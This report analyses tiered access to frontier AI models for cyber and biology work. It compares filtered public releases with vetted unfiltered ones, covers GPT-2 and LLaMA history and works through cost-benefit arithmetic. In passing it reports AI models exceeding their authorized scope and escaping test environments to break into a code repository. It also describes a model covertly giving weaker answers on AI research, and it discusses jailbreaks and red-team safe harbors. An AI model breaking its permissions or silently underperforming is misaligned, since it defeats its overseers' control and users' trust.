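On RemoteExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks and failed only one, which implies a set of about 20. Astra with Blue refused them all. Blue often leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place, so the refusals could have come from the filters, the model's training or both. Running Astra with Red access would help separate these causes. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so the extra training evidently made it more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

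A separate model also needs separate safety testing. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did another evaluation for GPT-5.6-Cyber before launching it and concluded that it was still below Critical. When two tiers share weights, one measurement of what the model can do without filters applies to both.

On the other hand, retraining lets a developer keep strong refusals in the public model. Anthropic's public and vetted users share the same weights, so a refusal trained into them would apply to both groups, and Anthropic has to rely on classifiers to block much of the high-risk dual-use work. Anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the model that Mythos users have. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would still face a model that turned down 98 percent of OpenAI's advanced requests. Those requests didn't use jailbreaks, however, and a good jailbreak may overcome trained refusals too.

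Retraining can also make the vetted version less likely to exceed its permissions. This matters because security teams often let a model work on its own near systems it has no permission to touch. In a test with a tempting target outside the agreed scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber broke the limits in 5.51 percent of runs when it had no added safety instructions. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 percent. OpenAI had a strong reason to work on this, because its 5.6 models had escaped test environments over the summer and broken into part of a large online code repository. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports, citing CyberScoop, that training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of that break-in. The model may therefore do better on tests that resemble the incident than in unfamiliar situations.

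OpenAI's Cyber models are good evidence about how vetting works and what professionals do when a model refuses less often. GPT-5.5 with trusted access, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue, and Astra with Red are better evidence about how filters affect a single model.

### Google's releases and OpenAI's biology program

In September 2026, Google introduced a security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, alongside the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the end of that month, it announced Gemini 4 Argon and restricted who could use it first. This restricted start, like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April, is not yet a split, because a split also requires a filtered version for the public.

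OpenAI had a vetted tier for biology before Anthropic did. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program for institutions working in fields such as biodefense. OpenAI reviews each applicant's safety controls and intended use, then gives approved institutions a less restricted version of the model that still refuses to give details about making biological weapons. By comparison, Anthropic's public filters still block most biology research.

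### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI restricted access to a model long before it had safety filters that it could lift for some users. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text it is given, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model in stages, starting with a small version of 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

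Meanwhile, research partners could study the same larger versions that the public would get later. The partners included Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They studied how convincing readers found the text, whether extremists could adapt the model, and how well software could detect its output.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent graduate students from Brown University published their own model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That may be because the caution worked or because the model was never very dangerous, and the staged release could not show which. It did give researchers nine months to study the model before everyone had it.

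Meta tried to restrict access to LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters that it announced in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers for noncommercial use, and decided case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved applicants downloaded the files to their own machines.

About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not remove those already on people's computers. Within days of the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. In July 2023, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

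A single recipient can defeat this kind of vetting by passing on the files. A Mythos or Daybreak customer who shares a password also lets an outsider in, but the developer can end that access by closing the account, because the outsider has no copy of the model.

Developers do use this power. Anthropic switched off both tiers for everyone in June. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on February 1, 2027, and customers who still have it must move to another model. Meta could do neither with LLaMA. However, withdrawing access only stops future use, so a customer keeps any exploit already obtained from Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber after the account closes.

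The table compares the main cases. The user counts come from the developers or from press reports, and some cover a whole program rather than a single model.

| Release | Weights | What the developer lifted | For whom, and how many | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos beside Fable (June 2026) | Same | Filters for the user's own field | Approved organizations; about 40 had Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic later added about 150 | A government order suspended both tiers; access later widened through verification programs |
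| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April 2026) | Variant | Some trained refusals | Vetted vendors, organizations and researchers; OpenAI planned for thousands of people in the whole program | GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access (May 2026) | Same | Some classifier blocks | Verified defenders in the same program | Available through Daybreak Blue and Red |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May 2026) | Variant | More refusals; OpenAI added skill in June | A limited group defending critical infrastructure | OpenAI will remove it from its programming interface in February 2027 |
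| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue (August 2026) | Same | System-level cyber filters | Approved individuals and organizations; "thousands" of professionals in all of Daybreak by November | The model still refused nearly all advanced requests |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August 2026) | Variant | Most refusals of advanced requests | Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI opened it to all Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Red (2026) | Same | Some refusals | Approved organizations | OpenAI tightened the rules further for GPT-6.2 |
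| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | Variant | Refusals of authorized exploit work | Selected Red customers | OpenAI plans to include all Red customers |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Same, released in stages | The waiting period; there were no filters | Research partners, including four institutions | Others built a similar model; OpenAI released the full version after nine months |
| LLaMA (2023) | Same, as downloads | The bar on downloading | Researchers whom Meta approved case by case | The weights leaked in about a week, and Meta could not recall them |

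## The main positions on who should get what

Filters block some defenders and miss some attackers, and vetting can exclude the right people or admit the wrong ones. Some people think a developer should still release its model to everyone behind filters as soon as it can. Others want vetted defenders to have it first, with the filters lifted. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer both kinds of access at once, though they have disagreed about how many people to vet. Some critics reject the split, either because they object to a company deciding who may do research or because they think a model that needs such filters should not be on the market.

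### Release widely behind filters

One argument for a wide release is that the filters seldom trigger, so most customers get nearly the same product as they would without them. Anthropic says that more than 95 percent of early Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos, the unfiltered model.

If so, waiting holds up a lot of useful work. Anthropic's launch post says Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A developer that waits until its filters are precise holds back all such work, which has nothing to do with break-ins, because of a small share of requests. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who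 had recently joined Anthropic. He praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped Anthropic would tune them over time.

Supporters also argue that defense improves only when many people have the tool. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organizations have it. A week before the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards, so defenders who had not started using such models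 by then would face attackers who had.

This last argument fitted Fable 5 poorly in June, because the filters restricted security work most. A hospital could use the model to write software, but Opus 4.8 would answer many of its security team's questions instead. The argument fits Fable 5.1 better, since anyone can use that model to search source code for flaws.

The case for a wide release also depends on filters that stop most misuse. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it said its safeguards were strong enough. The company may have completed decisive tests in between, but it did not explain the change.

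Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and started Microsoft's first bug bounty program, wants broad access with fewer filters. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that filters slow down defenders, while attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models. She sees the software flaws themselves as the danger, and filters can make them harder to find but don't fix them. She would keep some safeguards and drop those most likely to block defenders or require a lot of extra computing.

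Moussouris compares the filters to the American export controls of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. As a result, browsers shipped with weak encryption, and attackers took advantage. The comparison supports her point that controls can hurt the side that obeys them. But encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a model that writes exploits can also be used to attack other people, so loose rules on the model are riskier than loose rules on encryption were.

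### Vetted defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) argues that the people who maintain the most important software should get the company's model before anyone else. Anthropic expects that models able to find and exploit serious flaws will soon spread, possibly to developers who will not restrict them, and maintainers need time to repair their software before that happens.

One of Anthropic's examples is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it in public. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have searched for similar flaws while the maintainers were still learning to use it. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, calls the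 maintainers' advantage "a head start".

The head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. By June, Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws a bigger obstacle than finding them. Supporters of a delay can argue that a public model might help attackers find any flaw that is still unpatched. Supporters of a wide release can reply that 200 organizations will never clear the backlog of unpatched flaws for everyone else.

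A year earlier, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out a general version of this strategy called differential access, which means shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The paper recommends that developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to medium-risk ones, and limit the riskiest to a few selected defenders. Developers would choose those defenders based on how securely they can use the capability and how much other people depend on them.

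*Asymmetry by Design* mainly criticizes developers for looking at how criminals might use a capability without checking whether important defenders could adopt it safely. Refusing everyone can leave organizations exposed to attackers who get similar tools elsewhere, for example by using open models slightly behind the best ones or by stealing a better one. The paper calls the resulting gap between attackers and defenders an "offensive overhang". Any vetting program is limited for the same reason, because an attacker who fails the check may still get similar tools elsewhere.

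Several of the paper's sample programs resemble what developers later built. One would let many well-intentioned hackers generate exploits under monitoring, much as OpenAI's programs do. Another would assemble a small group of trusted defenders, as Glasswing did. In the most restrictive, an operator such as a government would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organizations' defenses, so they would benefit without having access to it. Small businesses rank low under these criteria because few others depend on them and they often lack security staff. They would have to rely on products and patches from the organizations that developers choose.

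The file server example illustrated the other argument for vetting, which also applies to biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. That person can split an obviously dangerous question into several ordinary ones like this.

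Wybitul therefore wants developers to rely on evidence that is harder to fake than what a user writes in a conversation. Moderately risky topics might require an identity check, which costs less than $2, and the riskiest might require an official biosafety certificate. But these checks establish who a person is and provide only weak evidence of what the person intends. A certified virologist may have bad intentions, and a thief who takes over the virologist's account gets the same access. Wybitul expects strict checks to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but his system is an untested proposal.

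Even strong supporters of vetting would keep some limits for everyone. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends removing one category of content from the training data and having models refuse to give it to anyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. It would let verified scientists get a second category under their institutions' oversight, though developers could still withhold material on especially dangerous pathogens.

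### Both tiers at once

Wybitul's argument also supports offering both tiers together, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If a developer asks for verification only when it would otherwise refuse, a legitimate user can accept the refusal, as before, or pass the check and get an answer. Nobody has fewer options than under the filters alone, and safety need not suffer if the check keeps out nearly all adversaries.

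The argument is weaker if the developer starts requiring verification for questions people can already ask freely, because legitimate users then lose something. Wybitul thinks this loss is acceptable for research on pathogens. He estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, and he compares this with existing classifiers, which wrongly refuse about 0.5 percent.

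Having two tiers can also make the mistakes in each less harmful. The developer can keep its public filters strict because professionals can apply to have them lifted, and it can vet slowly because everyone else already has the filtered model. But a vetted tier may reduce the pressure to improve the filters. If the largest customers can get them lifted, the remaining complaints will come mostly from individuals and small firms.

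The companies also have a commercial reason to do both. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that selective access lets them keep hacking tools away from criminals and still earn money from increasingly powerful models. Organizations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios adds that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A company that gets early access may build products that its rivals cannot match.

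### How many people to vet

OpenAI argued for a larger vetted group on April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

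OpenAI argues that it makes little sense to wait for one especially dangerous release, because attackers are already experimenting with existing models and people can get stronger results from those models by giving them more computing power. It also holds that risk depends on the model, the user and the level of access. It wants objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly apply automatically, so that any legitimate defender, large or small, can qualify.

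Anthropic defended limiting access to a small group by arguing that a few organizations protect a great many people. It said its partners' systems made up a very large part of what attackers everywhere could target. For most of the roughly 150 partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank or a hospital would benefit from a safer operating system without using Mythos itself.

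The press overstated the dispute by summarizing it as about 40 organizations against thousands of individuals. Anthropic had 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 additional organizations, and it later gave the total as roughly 50. The companies were also judging different models. OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, while Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally. OpenAI also started with small groups for its most permissive models.

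The companies differed more deeply in how they chose who got access. Anthropic selected the organizations whose security mattered most to others, whereas OpenAI wanted rules that any legitimate defender could meet. A trustworthy two-person security firm could pass an identity check but was unlikely to be important enough for Glasswing.

The companies' policies have since become more similar. On October 6, Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI has made its most permissive models harder to get and generally no longer offers them to individuals.

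### The company as judge

The loudest criticism of Fable 5's launch concerned a restriction on AI research. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that Fable would give weaker help when it detected work on the most advanced AI systems, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users were notified when the cyber and biology filters triggered, but not when this restriction did, so a researcher could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort.

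Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but many researchers objected to the principle. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research, so the restriction would not stop the most advanced systems from improving and would widen the gap between Anthropic and everyone else.

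Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the restriction would also slow work in other fields. Someone studying cancer or Alzheimer's disease may need to develop new AI methods. He thought concentrating these capabilities in a few companies was bad for humanity on balance.

Anthropic apologized within a day and made the restriction visible. Some critics thought this solved only half of the problem. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal entirely. In November, Anthropic instead trained limits on some AI research into the weights of version 5.2, though it disclosed them.

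Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, gave the fullest version of the objection in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. In his view, science advances when many independent people test each other's ideas. If a few companies hold the best models and decide who may use them for research, they influence which ideas others can test. He did not want every filter removed, and he expected a new model's filters to make mistakes. He wanted Anthropic to create a program that gave academics and people at nonprofits the model without its safeguards.

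Lambert himself proposes a vetted tier, so he objects mainly to who gets in. A company could address his objection by admitting more researchers. That wouldn't resolve Howard's objection, because Anthropic would still write the rules for its competitors.

One response is to let someone outside the company do more of the judging. For the riskiest category, Wybitul would rely on certificates that governments already issue, though researchers in countries without them would need another route. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. A developer would still have to decide which certificates or bodies to trust.

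### A safe harbor for outside testers

Researchers who test a company's safeguards have a particular reason to distrust that company's choice of who gets unfiltered access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, and the company may mistake the tester for a criminal. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

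Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions among people in the field, that fear of losing their accounts leads some researchers to choose less dangerous topics or delay publication. Others share their findings only with close colleagues. The public then learns less about flaws that attackers may find anyway.

The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would offer legal protection to good-faith researchers who follow its rules for testing and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access to the model. The US Department of Justice set a partial precedent in 2022, when it issued guidance against prosecuting good-faith research in ordinary computer security.

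One worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts deserve protection, which would mean giving up some of their power to choose their own critics. Alternatively, a company could keep that power and continue suspending suspicious accounts, but give researchers a transparent way to appeal, so that it has to explain its decisions.

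Longpre and colleagues do not accept company-run research programs as a substitute. They report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programs. Applicants without connections might get no reply or an unexplained rejection. A company can also favor researchers who share its values. The programs they criticized were meant for testing, whereas most Mythos and Daybreak customers want to protect their own systems. The conflict of interest arises when a vetted user also publicly judges the developer's safeguards.

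A safe harbor would let people who try to get past Fable's classifiers keep their accounts and publish their results. It would not lift any filters, so a biologist whom the classifiers block would be no better off. The proposal gives outsiders a way to check the public tier but does not settle the question of vetted access. Protected testers would also generate traffic that looks like misuse, and the developer would have to tell their attacks apart from real ones.

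### Keep the model back

The other argument against the split is that a model this dangerous should not be sold, however good its filters seem. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and if the possible harm is very large, even rare failures may be too many.

Few prominent people took this position at the launch, and none of the critics Goldman quotes asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Lambert came close when he wrote, "Don't release the model if you can't hit your safety targets." But he was criticizing the hidden restriction on AI research, and he kept using the model.

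The US government briefly acted on similar reasoning. CyberScoop reports that officials ordered the June suspension because they thought if American researchers could get past Fable's filters, foreign adversaries could too. The order covered only foreigners, so officials were not objecting to release altogether. Some security experts disagreed with the officials, saying the research had not shown anyone reaching the dangerous new capabilities.

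Anthropic relied on the same premise when it refused to release Mythos Preview to the public in April, but it treated the refusal as temporary and gave vetted defenders access. Someone who wants no release at all must also believe that vetting is too unreliable or that even defenders should do without the model. The main objection is that others will build similar models, which Anthropic estimates will take 6 to 12 months. If that is right, withholding a model gains some time, and how useful that time is depends on what defenders can do without the model.

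### A simple comparison

Much of this disagreement comes down to a few quantities. For the public tier, let *B* be the value of the legitimate work it allows in a year. Let *A* be the number of attempts at misuse, *q* the share that gets through, and *H* the average harm from each success. Then:

Net value of the public tier = *B* − *A* × *q* × *H*

The vetted tier needs a separate sum for each account. Let *R* be the value of the work that the account holder regains when the developer lifts the filters, and *p* the chance that someone misuses the account during the year. Then:

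Net value of a vetted account = *R* − *p* × *H*

For simplicity, *H* is the same in both tiers, though a vetted user with bad intentions might do more damage. *H* should include only harm that attackers could not have caused with other tools. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Legitimate work the public tier allows (*B*) | $1,000 million a year |
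| Attempts at misuse (*A*) | 10,000 a year |
| Share that gets through (*q*) | 0.1% |
| Harm from each success (*H*) | $20 million |
| Work regained by a vetted account (*R*) | $200,000 a year |
| Chance that someone misuses the account (*p*) | 0.2% a year |

In the public tier, 10 attempts succeed and cause $200 million of harm, leaving a net value of $800 million. The tier would break even if 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded, because 50 successes would cause $1 billion of harm.

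A vetted account brings $200,000 of regained work and an expected harm of $40,000, for a net value of $160,000. The break-even chance of misuse is *R* divided by *H*, or 1 percent a year. If more than one account in a hundred is misused each year, the vetted tier does more harm than good, even if most of its members are honest.

The break-even point also helps explain the dispute over how widely to grant access. Suppose that 40 organizations that maintain critical software each regain $5 million of work. The developer can then tolerate a 25 percent chance of misuse per account. If it instead admits 5,000 individuals who each regain $50,000 of work, it can tolerate only a 0.25 percent chance. The larger program regains more work in total, $250 million against $200 million, but its limit on misuse per account is a hundred times stricter.

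A developer can relax that limit by giving the larger group less dangerous access. If the remaining safeguards reduce the harm from a misused account to $2 million, the break-even chance for the 5,000 individuals rises to 2.5 percent. OpenAI's tiers of vetted access follow this logic.

By the same calculation, a head start for vetted defenders is worth much more when the filters are weak. Suppose the developer delays the public release by two months so that vetted defenders can patch their software, and that this halves *H*. With the numbers in the table, the delay costs about $133 million in lost net value and later saves $100 million a year. It pays for itself after 16 months, by which time other companies may have released similar models. If the filters let through 0.4 percent of attempts instead of 0.1 percent, the delay costs only $33 million and saves $400 million a year, so it pays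 for itself in a month.

Each position makes a different claim about these quantities:

| Position | Quantity in dispute | What its supporters believe |
|---|---|---|
| Release widely behind filters | *B* and *q* | The filters let through most valuable work and little misuse |
| Narrow the filters (Moussouris) | *B* and *H* | Filters cost defenders a lot, and attackers have other models anyway |
| Vetted defenders first | *H* | Each successful attack does more damage until maintainers have patched critical software |
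| Both tiers, with a small vetted group | *R* | A few organizations account for much of the benefit |
| Both tiers, with a large vetted group | *p* | Identity checks and monitoring can keep misuse rare among thousands of people |
| No company as judge | *B* and *R* | Developers undervalue independent research, including research by their rivals |
| Keep the model back | *q* and *H* | Filters will fail too often when the harm could be this large |

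The quantities also affect one another. Anthropic raised *B* but lowered *R* when it let everyone search source code with Fable 5.1, because security teams no longer needed vetting for that work. The vetted tier is now needed only for riskier work, such as writing exploits, so each vetted account may offer less benefit and more danger than before.

A low average rate of misuse can also hide a high chance of at least one misuse, which is the outcome that worries people most. If each account has a 0.2 percent chance of being misused in a year, and the accounts are independent, a program of 40 accounts has about an 8 percent chance of at least one misuse that year. In a program of 5,000, at least one is almost certain. A developer may accept that when the likely result is a break-in at one company, but it should be far less willing to do so in biology, where a single misuse could start an epidemic.

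The table only partly captures the objection to companies as judges. A developer estimates most of these quantities from its own records, and it earns money when the result supports release. An outsider can therefore accept the formula and still reject the developer's estimates. Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor would let independent testers estimate *q* for the public tier, but they would learn little about *p* because the developer keeps the records of what vetted users do.

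## What different users gain and lose

Most people who use Claude Fable lose little to its filters. Penetration testers and laboratory biologists lose most of what makes it better than an older model, unless they pass vetting. Other people benefit without using either tier, for example when a browser maker fixes a flaw that Mythos found.

### Ordinary users

Someone who writes software or fills in spreadsheets with Fable gets almost the same performance as a Mythos user. Anthropic has published scores for both tiers on a few tests. The last column of the table shows scores for the best publicly available Opus model at the time, which is roughly what people would have had without Fable.

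| Test and model version | Fable | Mythos | Public Opus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified, version 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 52.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, version 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |

On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, the filters barely lowered Fable's score, and it kept an 11-point lead over Opus 4.8. The filters made no difference on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model can operate a computer.

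Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic reports that the filters triggered in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, and that Opus 4.8 then took over. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points and Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6, so the filters removed about 70 percent of the new model's advantage. If the whole gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from the trials where the filters triggered, the success rate in those trials fell by about 18 points. The filters may have triggered most on tasks where the stronger model helps most, or switching models partway through a task may itself lower the success rate.

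Long tasks give a filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly blocks one request in a hundred, and each mistake is independent. Someone who asks a single question has a 1 percent chance of being blocked, while a model that works alone through 50 steps has about a 40 percent chance of being blocked at least once.

Anthropic attributed the gap between the tiers on Terminal-Bench 4.0 mainly to the cyber safeguards. The programmer paddo objects in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This fits Anthropic's description of the 66 tasks as mostly science and engineering problems, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making programs run faster on graphics chips. But solving a harmless problem can involve steps that look like an attack, such as taking apart a compiled program. Each score also has a standard error of 1.6 to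 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

The gap for version 5.2 is only 0.7 points, but it was measured on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science. Scores on that test had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points in September, so a 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Anthropic gave no separate Mythos 5.1 score for the test. The filters probably interrupt less work than they did, but comparing gaps of 5.1 and 0.7 points on different tests can't show how much less.

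Fable's advantage matters most for large jobs. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each do part of the job. Over eight days, they produced a system that starts on a laptop. Few customers need anything like that, and Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, so many people would lose little without access to Fable.

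### Who bears the blocks

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. They could still place a very heavy burden on a few professions. Because malicious requests are rare, almost all of the sessions that trigger the filters could also be false alarms.

Suppose that people send a million requests and that 100 of them are malicious. The classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 4 percent of the rest. It therefore stops 99 malicious requests and 39,996 harmless ones, or about 404 harmless requests for each malicious one. In general, if *m* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks:

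Harmless requests blocked per malicious request blocked = *f* × (1 − *m*) / (*d* × *m*)

With the same classifier, the ratio would fall to about 40 if 1,000 of the million requests were malicious. Perfect detection would hardly change the ratio, but halving *f* would halve it, so a developer that wants to spare harmless users has to lower *f*.

Suppose security and biology staff send 50,000 of the harmless requests and everyone else sends the other 949,900. Suppose also that the filter still wrongly blocks 4 percent of harmless requests overall, but only 1 percent of those from everyone else, or 9,499. The other 30,497 mistaken blocks fall on the security and biology staff, who lose 61 percent of their harmless requests.

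Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, which left biologists mostly without the model for the time being. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Blocking these queries let programmers and office workers use Fable earlier.

### Security professionals without vetting

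Security staff who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable lose more than those who only have to find it. Anthropic measured finding and exploiting flaws separately in a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software for flaws. Each model started from about 830 entry points in 228 projects, with no hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found something at about the same rate, in 78.7 and 79.4 percent of trials respectively. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution in 17 cases, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

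In another test, the models had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131.

An engineer who maintains a file server can do much of her work without vetting, because she needs to find and repair flaws, and Fable has let her search source code for them since September. A penetration tester also has to show the client that a break-in works. When Fable blocks a request for help with that, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. Mythos 5 scored 78 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

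The filters also block some harmless work because it resembles an attack. In the ProgramBench test, a model gets only a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. A company that has lost the source code of an old program might need this kind of work. In June, Anthropic gave no separate result for Fable 5 because its cyber filters blocked the task. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 87.6 percent, so the filters apparently no longer stop all such work.

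Defensive work has also become easier. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than the older Opus 5. A defender who keeps running into blocks may therefore do better with Opus 5 than with the stronger Fable 5.1. The sample would not include people who had already given up on Claude for security work.

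### Biologists and doctors without vetting

The August update helped patients, doctors and nurses far more than researchers. Anthropic wrote that Fable still handed off dual-use requests, including those for molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

This is hard to fix with a better classifier, because even one that can tell a patient's question from a toxicologist's can't tell one toxicologist from another. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to do the same today would look like a request for a poison, and in a sense it would be one. Live vaccines pose a similar problem, because their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

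Researchers blocked by the filters still have a capable model, since Opus 5 had become the fallback for biology by August. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a chemical sample that a contract laboratory had already analyzed. The model measured the purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. The purity analysis took 19 minutes, and an analysis of the molecule's structure, run at the same time, took 23. This single routine sample is little evidence of how the model would handle difficult ones, but much routine laboratory work appears to need neither Fable nor vetting.

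### How far the blocks have fallen

Anthropic has announced three large reductions in blocks since June. Each has a different baseline, so nobody should add them up.

| Change | What fell | Compared with | Where Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August update to Fable 5 | Biology fallbacks, by about 85% | Fable 5 at its June launch | Its products in general, in its own testing |
| Fable 5.1, September | Cyber interventions, by about 60% | Fable 5 | Claude Code, its programming tool |
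| Fable 5.2, November | All blocks, by about 55% (cyber about 60%, biology about 40%) | Fable 5.1 | claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, in early testing |

Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1* gives the baseline for the September figure. Axios describes the figure more cautiously, as a reduction per session that some users could see. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic as saying that part of this reduction came from letting people use Fable to look for software flaws, so not all of it reflects a more accurate filter.

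Successive reductions compound. If a Claude Code user had 100 cyber blocks with Fable 5, a 60 percent cut would leave 40, and another 60 percent cut would leave 16, a fall of 84 percent over the two releases. For biology, 100 blocks in June would become 15 in August and 9 in November. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and perhaps on different kinds of request.

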